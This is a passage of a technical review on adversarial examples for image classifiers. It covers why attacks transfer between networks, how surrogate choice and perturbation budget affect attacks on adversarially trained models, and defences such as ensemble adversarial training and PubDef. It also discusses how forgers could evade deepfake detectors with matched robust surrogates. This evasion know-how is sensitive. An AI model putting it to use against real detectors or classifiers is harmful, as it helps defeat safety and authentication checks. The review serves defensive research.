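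A second version made the test harder by always giving each class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the second.

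To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained networks of the designs that had learned most from those images. Five designs make a small sample, but the result supports the idea that transfer occurs when two models use the same features.

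### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might add faint traces of features people can see, such as those of a cat. He found that this leakage could explain a little of the accuracy in the version with random labels. It is a less plausible explanation for the harder version, in which the visible features point strongly to the wrong class.

Goh also objected that, under this definition, a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the new networks would not have learned to classify real images from such combinations. The reply is convincing because only the fragile part would have changed in the relabelled images, and that part contains no information about the class.

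Preetum Nakkiran posed a more serious challenge by constructing adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not others trained separately. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial examples gave test accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed replacements. With Nakkiran's examples, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

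Nakkiran's result disproves the claim that every adversarial example exploits a predictive feature, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other causes exist. But the result strengthens their explanation of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer.

People also seem able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. But guessing a machine's answer from a list is different from seeing a cat in a picture of a dog, so people may still ignore these features in ordinary life.

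### What recent work supports

Crawford and colleagues propose that attacks exploit two separate weaknesses: predictive features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell them apart, they measured how strongly each successful adversarial example changed the average output of four copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting weights. A score of 1 means the average output changed as much as it would between real images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed.

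For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64% of the successful examples scored below 0.1 at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Attacks of the usual size on standard networks therefore depend almost entirely on something the copies share.

Since the score itself measures transfer, it can't prove that shared features are the cause. Crawford and colleagues got better evidence from a separate test, in which they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. Ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while those designed not to transfer returned to the original label 86% of the time. These also sat in sharp dips of the loss for the wrong label, which supports Demontis and colleagues' view that attacks on a bumpy loss transfer poorly.

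Evidence from larger networks also supports gradient alignment as an explanation for transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) marked each colour value of an image as +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether raising it would increase the loss, decrease it or hardly affect it. These maps showed almost no similarity between standard networks, or between standard and adversarially trained ones. The similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained networks, even those with different designs, and attacks also transferred more strongly between them.

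Sharing a design was not enough for attacks to transfer between models. With a budget of 4/255, PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images. A white-box attack fooled it on 32.2%. Attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks of different designs had an average success rate of 5.8%. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the danger for classifiers when they warn that breaking one model exposes the whole family.

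Shared training history also seems to matter. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the pair of detectors. Attacks tended to transfer between detectors with the same pretraining (the general training a network receives before its final task), though the strength of this effect varied by attack. A target may therefore resist a transferred attack only because the surrogate was a poor match.

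*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions only if the directions for different concepts overlap. For example, three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but strengthening one by 1 then weakens the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change one concept by altering others. Stevinson and colleagues found that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would let an attack made on one model fool another.

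Their explanation is compatible with shared features, because the data influence which concepts overlap. But an attack on the input can transfer even between networks whose internals differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function with differently oriented internal representations. Every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them, but an attack that directly alters the internal signals usually does not.

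### Transfer between standard and adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between simple and wide CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained in different ways. They computed seven-step PGD examples with a budget of 8 on one network, then tested them on another that had started from different random weights. The table gives the accuracy of the two wide target networks.

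| Source of the attack | Standard wide target | Adversarially trained wide target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Simple, standard | 10.9% | 86.4% |
| Wide, standard | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Simple, adversarially trained | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| Wide, adversarially trained | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| Target's own gradients (white-box) | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Attacks made on the wide standard network lowered the adversarially trained target's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Attacks made on the smaller adversarially trained network lowered it by 15.2 points, and those made on an independently trained copy of the target by 23.1 points. The white-box attack, which uses the target's own weights, reduced accuracy by 37.3 points, so attacks from the copy did more than three-fifths as much damage without access to those weights.

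Gradient alignment explains this order well if, as Wang and colleagues found, adversarially trained networks resemble one another and differ from standard ones. Mądry and colleagues measured gradient angles only on MNIST, where the gradients of two standard networks were somewhat correlated and those of two FGSM-trained networks much less so. Accuracy under transferred PGD was 26.0% for the standard pair and 54.1% for the FGSM-trained pair, although white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network to zero. Training can therefore make attacks transfer less well without making the network more robust to white-box attacks.

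The linear account fails for the standard wide target. The attack transferred from the target's copy reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, while the white-box attack reduced it to 4.1%. If the loss were linear within the ball, no transferred perturbation could do more harm than a white-box one, so the loss must curve there.

Adversarially trained networks were poor surrogates for the standard target, which kept almost 80% accuracy. Their smoother loss should have made them good surrogates, so smoothness can't be the main explanation for these results. Such networks may do better with large budgets. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, attacks made on one adversarially trained surrogate fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time on average, though the researchers caution that such large perturbations can simply spoil the image.

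The results also limit what we can conclude about modern adversarial training from Tramèr and colleagues' boundary measurements. If PGD training had hardly moved the decision boundary, attacks transferred from a standard network should have lowered accuracy by far more than 1.3 points. The smaller perturbation budget may explain part of the difference.

Shared non-robust features best explain why attacks made on standard surrogates transfer differently from those made on adversarially trained ones. An attack on a standard network mostly changes non-robust features, which the adversarially trained target has learned not to use. Standard networks all use these features, so attacks transfer easily among them.

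Ilyas and colleagues' theory is less complete for attacks between adversarially trained networks, which should have few non-robust features left to share. These networks may instead share features that are harder to alter but still change within the budget. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) similarly suggest that adversarial training gives different models similar robust features and hence a shared weakness. Crawford and colleagues' results are also consistent with each network having some weaknesses of its own. At 8/255, 37% of the successful attacks on their adversarially trained network hardly affected its copies, compared with 0.2% for the standard network. This helps explain why attacks made on a copy work less well than attacks made on the target itself.

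The attacker's choice of loss also affects transfer. The attack that maximised the gap between wrong and correct logits was about as strong as PGD when computed directly on the wide adversarially trained network. When computed on the copy and transferred, it left the network with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% under transferred PGD. A strong white-box attack can therefore transfer poorly, even between networks with the same design and training.

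The figures for adversarially trained networks give little support for Mądry and colleagues' conclusion that larger networks are less susceptible to transfer. Under attacks from their own copies, the simple network kept 57.7% accuracy and the wide network kept 64.2%. But the simple network started from a lower clean accuracy of 79.4%, so it lost 21.7 points, while the wide network lost 23.1. Adversarial training more clearly helped against standard surrogates, raising the wide network's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 86.0%.

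## How well do adversarially trained models withstand transferred attacks?

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost little accuracy to attacks computed on standard networks and much more to attacks computed on other adversarially trained networks. Later studies with newer networks and attacks found the same pattern. On ImageNet, attacks computed on a standard network rarely fool a well-trained robust network, but computing them on a better-matched network can make them about ten times as successful.

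### Thirteen attacks without the target's weights

In *RobustBlack*, Mohamed Djilani, Salah Ghamizi and Maxime Cordy tested 13 attacks that do not use the target's weights. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong.

Nine of the 13 are pure transfer attacks. Most refine PGD to keep the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate. For instance, MI-FGSM carries momentum from earlier gradients into each new step, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that small shifts of the image matter less. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the networks produced during that training.

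The other four attacks send queries to the target:

- Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, needs the target's scores. It had up to 1,000 queries per image.
- SignFlip randomly reverses the direction of a few changes at a time and needs only the target's labels. It also had up to 1,000 queries.
- BASES attacks a group of surrogates together and uses the target's answers to decide how much weight to give each one.
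- TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on several surrogates, then uses queries to search among the perturbations that the generator can produce.

With standard surrogates, MI-FGSM changed an undefended ResNet-50's prediction on 57.8% of images, BASES on 81.1% and LGV on 90.1%. The table gives success rates against three adversarially trained networks, again with standard surrogates. The ResNets had ordinary adversarial training. Swin-L, a large transformer, also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation, and its robust accuracy of 59.6% was the highest in the study.

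| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | One surrogate | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| TI-FGSM | One surrogate | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| LGV | One surrogate | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates, queries | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Four surrogates, queries | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | Queries (labels) | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square | Queries (scores) | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
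| AutoAttack | Full access | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Each pure transfer attack succeeded on about 1% to 3% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%, so the network's resistance to transferred attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who has its weights.

Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, was the most successful attack without those weights. BASES and TREMBA also query the target, but they search only among perturbations derived from their surrogates, and standard surrogates yield poor ones for a robust target. Square Attack does not have this restriction, but it may need hundreds of queries for a single image, which an operator can notice or limit.

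Models with better white-box robustness generally resisted transferred attacks better, but this trend disappeared among networks with the same kind of training. AutoAttack's white-box success rate fell from 50.5% on ResNet-18 to 42.9% on a wide ResNet-50, while the success rate of transferred MI-FGSM attacks stayed at 1.3%. At such low rates, a difference of 0.1 points is only five images, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

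### More steps, more queries and larger perturbations

To test whether the success rates were low because the attacks stopped too early, *RobustBlack* gave BASES and TREMBA four times as much computation at the same perturbation budget. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, BASES then succeeded 2.6% of the time and TREMBA 5.2%, so stopping too early was not the main cause.

Larger perturbations helped the attacks much more. When the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255 and then 16/255, MI-FGSM's success rate against this network rose from 1.5% to 3.5% and then 10.5%. TREMBA's rose from 3.6% to 9.5% and then 32.7%. Even at 16/255, running MI-FGSM for five times as many steps only raised its success rate from 10.5% to 12.7%.

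Swin-L resisted the attacks better at the largest budget, where MI-FGSM succeeded 3.4% of the time and TREMBA 16.4%. Adversarial training therefore still helps against transferred attacks some way beyond the usual budget, at least when the surrogate is a standard network.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

An attacker can download robust networks as easily as standard ones. *RobustBlack* repeated the attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101 from RobustBench as the surrogate, and compared it with a standard network of the same design. For BASES and TREMBA, which need several surrogates, the robust set also included Swin-B, a smaller relative of the Swin-L target. Each cell shows the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

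| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |
| GHOST | 49.4% → 18.0% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% |
| BASES | 81.1% → 17.9% | 2.4% → 12.0% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% → 67.5% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% |

Switching to a robust surrogate made GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, 15 times as successful against Swin-L. BASES became ten times as successful, reaching 12.55%, nearly half of AutoAttack's 26%. Averaged over all the attacks and robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Against the standard target they lowered it by 35 points, so a wrong guess about the target's training can greatly reduce an attack's success.

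Attacks seem to transfer better between robust networks when those networks were trained similarly. Swin-B and Swin-L come from the same team and had the same kind of training. With Swin-B in its ensemble, BASES achieved 48% of AutoAttack's success rate against Swin-L and 46% against ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network from the same team. It achieved 24% against ResNet-18, which was trained differently. GHOST did not use Swin-B, and its share varied much less, from 28% to 36%. There are few targets here, but the results suggest that a shared training recipe matters more than a shared design.

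LGV gained almost nothing from the robust surrogate because its extra training destroys the surrogate's robustness. All ten networks collected from this stage had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten GHOST variants of the same surrogate averaged 51.5%. The LGV networks behaved like standard surrogates, with 81.3% success against the standard target and 1.6% against Swin-L. This is good evidence that the other attacks gained from the surrogate's robustness rather than from something else about that network.

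The usual explanation of transfer fits these results. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets resembled those of robust surrogates more than those of standard surrogates, even when the models' designs were very different.

### The same effect across 181 models

Testing only a few targets could give a misleading picture. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on a much larger collection of 181 models, with the defended ones taken from RobustBench. For each dataset, their surrogates were the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models, plus several undefended ones. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

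The table shows the targets' average error rate without an attack and the average number of percentage points the attacks added. The ranges in the last column cover the three defended surrogates.

| Targets | Error, no attack | Added, undefended surrogates | Added, defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 71.4 | 14.7 to 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 2.5 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
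| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 33.2 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 1.7 | 3.4 to 4.4 |

Matching the surrogate to the target worked in all four cases. The gap is wider for the best attack, which an attacker would use, than for an average one. The best attack added 4.6 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets with undefended surrogates, and 17.2 points with a defended surrogate. Most published tests of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates, so they make defended models look safer than they are.

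Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a more robust surrogate is better for attacking defended models. They picked ten CIFAR-10 surrogates from across the robustness ranking and found correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness hardly matters, but with only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could be a real effect or chance.

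### Should a defender hide how it trained its model?

Since matching helps the attacker, a defender might benefit from keeping its training method secret, or even from sometimes deploying an undefended model. Fenaux and colleagues modeled this choice as a game between attacker and defender. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, another refinement of PGD.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
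|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always deploys a defended model and the attacker knows it, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. Suppose instead that the defender secretly deploys an undefended model with probability p. The expected error rate is then

- 58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate
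- 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p) if the attacker uses a defended one.

Attacks from the two surrogates both give an error rate of 36.07% at p ≈ 0.215. The attacker then gains nothing by preferring either surrogate, so this is the defender's best choice of p. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

The saving was zero for seven of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and never more than 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues take the saving as a sign that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict is tiny here. The game also leaves out white-box and query attacks. A defender who followed this strategy would answer about a fifth of requests with an undefended model, which those attacks could fool easily.

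### A mixture of a robust and a standard model

*RobustBlack* also tested an ImageNet version of MixedNUTS, which combines a standard network with a robust one. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate in the study against this model, at 25.5%, slightly below the 26.0% against Swin-L. But MixedNUTS was less resistant than some of the other models to attacks transferred from standard surrogates. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.0% of images, compared with 0.6% for Swin-L, and BASES succeeded on 4.8%, twice its rate against the much less robust ResNet-18.

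The researchers suspect that perturbations made on a standard surrogate can easily fool the standard component, whose confident mistake may then decide the answer on images where the robust component is unsure. AutoAttack has to push the combined output across the decision boundary, so it also has to overcome the robust component, which is hard on most images.

If this is right, the mixture should instead resist attacks better than Swin-L when the surrogate is robust, because attacks from robust surrogates transfer poorly to standard networks and the mixture's standard component would still tend to vote for the correct label. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM did succeed less often against the mixture (7.6% of images) than against Swin-L (8.9%), as did GHOST (6.7% and 8.2%).

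The mixture's weakness is small in absolute terms. Transferred attacks all succeeded against it far less often than AutoAttack, which succeeded 25.5% of the time, so there is no sign that gradient masking caused AutoAttack to overestimate the mixture's robustness. The mixture is vulnerable to attacks from a wider range of surrogates than a purely robust model is.

### Are adversarially trained models better surrogates in general?

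*RobustBlack* found that robust surrogates do worse against standard targets, but Awad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. They chose eight surrogates and 16 larger targets from standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 network designs. Their attack, MIG, averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one to find the pixels that contribute most to the prediction. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images.

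| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks transferred from adversarially trained surrogate models reduced accuracy more than attacks from standard surrogates did. The difference was about six points for standard targets and 35 points for adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues describe this as a paradox, since a defence that protects one model creates a better tool for attacking others.

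The adversarially trained targets in this study were much weaker than those in *RobustBlack*. Awad and colleagues trained them with the faster "free" method by Shafahi and colleagues, using a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Under a white-box PGD attack at 4/255, their 36 networks kept about 6% to 19% accuracy, while *RobustBlack*'s ResNet-50 kept 35% under the stronger AutoAttack. The transfer test used perturbations eight times as large as those in training. The 13.2% accuracy therefore measures robustness far outside the training budget and does not contradict the low success rates at 4/255.

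*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had already found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has had a little adversarial training. The study computed attacks on ResNet-50 networks whose ℓ2 training budgets ranged from 0 to 5. Each attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded on four targets without adversarial training. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

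| Training budget of the surrogate | VGG16 | Xception | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 45.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 56.1% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. Yet training the surrogate with this budget nearly doubled the success rate of transferred attacks on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT, a transformer. The best budget was about 0.1 for convolutional targets and somewhat higher for transformers, and success fell as the budget grew further. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

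Springer and colleagues attribute this to the features that the networks share. They altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it as it would to a second image, then measured how similarly the target responded to the altered image and the second image. On VGG16, the cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.33 with a standard surrogate, 0.53 with one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with a budget of 5. A slightly robust network seems to lose features unique to it and keep those that many networks use. A very robust one also loses the non-robust features on which standard targets depend.

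### Why the studies disagree

All four studies agree about adversarially trained targets, for which robust surrogates were better. Their disagreement concerns standard targets only.

| Study | Robust surrogates | Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Better surrogate for standard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBlack* | Strong models from RobustBench | 4/255 | Standard |
| Fenaux and colleagues | RobustBench models, weakest to strongest | 4/255 or 8/255 | Standard |
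| Awad and colleagues | Weakly trained (ℓ∞, 2/255) | 16/255 | Robust, by a modest margin |
| Springer and colleagues | Very weakly trained (ℓ2, 0.1 to 1) | 16/255 | Slightly robust, by a wide margin |

Training strength accounts for part of the difference. The ℓ2 length of the largest allowed change gives a rough comparison of the training budgets. On an image of this size, changing every colour value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 3, and changing every value by 4/255 gives about 6. Awad and colleagues' surrogates therefore had a training budget well above the best one in Springer and colleagues' study, and surrogates trained for RobustBench's ImageNet budget had a larger one still. The results follow the same order, with a large advantage for the weakest training, a modest one for Awad and colleagues' networks and a disadvantage for the leaderboard models.

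The attack budget probably matters too. An attack on a robust surrogate has to alter features that people can also see, and a budget of 4/255 is often too small for that. At 16/255, the attack can change these features enough to mislead standard networks, which also use them. That would explain why attacks from a robust Swin-B surrogate succeeded 78.5% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests at this budget. PGD examples from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded only 6.2% of the time. At 4/255, attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled a standard one on only 5.6% of images.

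Wang and colleagues' comparison at 16/255 also shows that a robust surrogate can look good because the standard surrogate it is compared with is poor. When they used a standard ConvNeXt-B with a stronger transfer attack, the success rate was 95.5%, higher than with the robust Swin-B.

Standard surrogates have an advantage when the surrogate and target are closely related, and *RobustBlack*'s standard surrogate and standard target were both residual networks. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks overall, but standard surrogates did better for several closely related pairs. For example, attacks from a standard DenseNet121 cut a standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those from the adversarially trained DenseNet121 cut it to 12.0%. Such similarity can't be the main reason for *RobustBlack*'s result, however, because Fenaux and colleagues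 also found that standard surrogates produced stronger attacks across 68 undefended ImageNet targets of many designs.

None of these studies compared both kinds of surrogate on standard targets while varying only the budget, so it is uncertain whether budget or training strength matters more. For an attacker limited to 4/255, the evidence suggests that standard surrogates work better against standard targets and robust surrogates work better against robust ones.

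Awad and colleagues' warning about a risk to the whole ecosystem is therefore too broad. Publishing a strongly robust model gives attackers little extra help against undefended models at small perturbation budgets. It helps them more against other robust models, but those models still withstand most such attacks. Attackers could also train their own robust surrogates, so keeping robust models private would offer limited protection.

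### An applied case: deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector decides whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated. People who make deepfakes have a reason to attack it, but usually won't have its weights. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors against PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack on deepfake detectors that also alters an image's frequency patterns. The ℓ∞ budget was 9/255.

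The researchers trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and manipulated videos, and tested them on other images from this collection and on Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. Against detectors without adversarial training, PGD examples computed on the same detector design succeeded 99.6% of the time on FaceForensics++, and those computed on other designs succeeded 89.8% of the time.

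They built training sets of 80% unaltered and 20% adversarial images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method attacks the current network at every training step. The table gives success rates averaged over all three attacks.

| Training | Familiar data, same design | Familiar data, other designs | New data, same design | New data, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
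| PGD examples from the same design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD examples from several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, adversarial training worked well and barely affected the detectors' ability to spot fakes. Their AUC, the probability that they rank a random fake above a random genuine image, stayed between 94% and 96%. On new data, the same training brought almost no benefit, and some versions did harm. For example, training on FGSM examples raised the success rate of attacks made on a model of the same design from 53.0% to 66.1%.

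The figures for new data are hard to interpret because Serrano and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, including images the detector would have misclassified anyway. The detectors' AUC on unaltered Celeb-DF-V2 images was only about 80%, so some of the failures must be ordinary mistakes. Still, an error rate above 50% is worse than guessing between two answers, so a detector with that error rate is of no practical use against such an attacker.

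The good results on familiar data also deserve some doubt. After training on PGD examples generated on their own architecture, the detectors made errors on at most 0.3% of PGD-perturbed images. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, succeeded on 7% to 43% of images, depending on the detector. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise PGD's perturbations without becoming robust throughout the norm ball, much as networks trained only on FGSM learn to recognise its perturbations.

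Serrano and colleagues call an attack white-box if it was computed on a detector of the same design as the target, but they computed every test attack on detectors without adversarial training. Against an adversarially trained detector, such an attack is only a transfer attack from the undefended version. The benchmark therefore omits both a true white-box attack on the retrained detectors and the matched surrogate that was so effective on ImageNet. A forger who adversarially trained a surrogate detector might do considerably better than the 6.2% in the last row.

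## Does training on other models' attacks protect better?

An operator who keeps a network's weights secret still has to defend against attacks computed on other models. Ordinary adversarial training prepares the network for a stronger attacker, one who has the weights, but it lowers clean accuracy considerably. Training on other models' attacks lowers clean accuracy less and can protect better against attacks of that kind. But this protection vanishes if an attacker obtains the weights, and it can shrink a lot when someone invents a better attack.

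### Ensemble Adversarial Training

One-step adversarial training can end in a degenerate minimum because the network being trained also supplies the gradients for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the attacks from fixed, pretrained models. Training the new network doesn't change these perturbations, so it can lower its loss on the perturbed inputs only by classifying them correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, a perturbation made on another model is also a fair approximation of the worst one in the norm ball.

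For each minibatch, the trainer randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed models. It then computes one-step attacks on the chosen model and replaces half of the images with the results. The trainer can compute attacks on the fixed models before training starts, so the method needs less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on data from several sources performs on data from another. Roughly, if a network resists the fixed attackers used in training, its error against a future transfer attacker is bounded as long as that attacker is not "much stronger" on average, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a much better method.

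The researchers tested the method on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/256. They computed five kinds of attack on three models not used in the training and on an ensemble of the three, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The table shows error rates, and its last column gives the highest of the 20.

| Network and training | Unaltered | One step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
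| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

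Ensemble training cut the larger network's worst transferred error from 34.5% to 27.0%, and raised its error on unaltered images by only 0.4 points. Adding a third fixed model to Inception v3's training gained only 0.6 points more. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because the network can't influence the attacks, and less because the attacks vary.

Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. On the standard Inception v3, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found. One-step adversarial training lowered this to 7%, and ensemble training raised it to 13% with two fixed models and 18% with three. The network was still not robust to white-box attacks, and multi-step attacks caused about as many errors as after one-step adversarial training.

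### A competition win and a stronger attack

In 2017 the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) held a competition in which entrants submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's work. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defences in the first development round. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network was 97.9% accurate without any attack.

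Tramèr and colleagues then published their network, and most entries in the final round built on it. The winning defence also averaged 95.3% accuracy, but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another team randomly perturbed each image before passing it to that network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack, including attacks computed with the published weights.

In the 2017 ImageNet tests, the strongest transferred attacks were simple one-step ones, because multi-step attacks did not transfer reliably. Other researchers soon made multi-step attacks transfer better by adding momentum, randomly changing the image, or taking gradients mainly through a residual network's shortcut connections. By 2020, an attack of the last kind, much stronger than those the guarantee covered, cut the accuracy of the best ensemble-trained network to 22% with perturbations of up to 16/255.

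Ensemble training still helped somewhat against the new attacks. But in a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step adversarial training, which researchers had by then applied to ImageNet, had superseded their results.

### PubDef's attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, revived the idea with a narrower aim. They leave some attacks to ordinary security measures, such as keeping the weights secret and limiting queries, and train the network only against attacks that these measures can't stop. Their method, PubDef, assumes an attacker with the following powers:

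- The attacker has full access to every public model for the same task and can use any of them as a surrogate.
- The attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, for lack of data, skill or money.
- The attacker can submit one or more altered inputs but can't run a query attack.

In their summary of *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), the researchers call this threat model "weaker" than the white-box, query and ordinary transfer settings. They expect it to be the most common because these attacks require the fewest resources. The limit on queries is most plausible for tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt can expose the attacker.

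### A game with a finite list of attacks

Under these rules, the attacker only has to choose a surrogate and an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues' test has 24 surrogates and 11 algorithms, so the defender faces at most 264 altered versions of each image and can compute them in advance. Ordinary adversarial training has to protect against every perturbation in the norm ball.

In the simplest version of the game, the defender trains a separate network against each attack and picks one at random for each input. Suppose there are two attacks, and each network is 95% accurate against its own attack and 50% accurate against the other. If the defender uses both networks equally often, the expected accuracy is 72.5% against either attack. If the defender favoured one network, the attacker could lower the expected accuracy by using the attack that the other network was trained against. For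 PGD on four real surrogates, the best mixture of four such networks had an expected accuracy of 73.0%.

A single network trained against all four attacks did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain by secretly switching between different kinds of defence. But this experiment suggests that training one network against all the attacks works better when the defender can anticipate them, because even the single network's worst result was 17 points above the best mixture.

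PubDef therefore trains one network, with the loss

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

Here xᵢ is the image altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight on that attack, with the weights summing to one. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered images. Because the altered images don't depend on θ, training needs no inner search through the norm ball and avoids the difficulties with Danskin's theorem. If the πᵢ are fixed, this amounts to standard training on an enlarged dataset.

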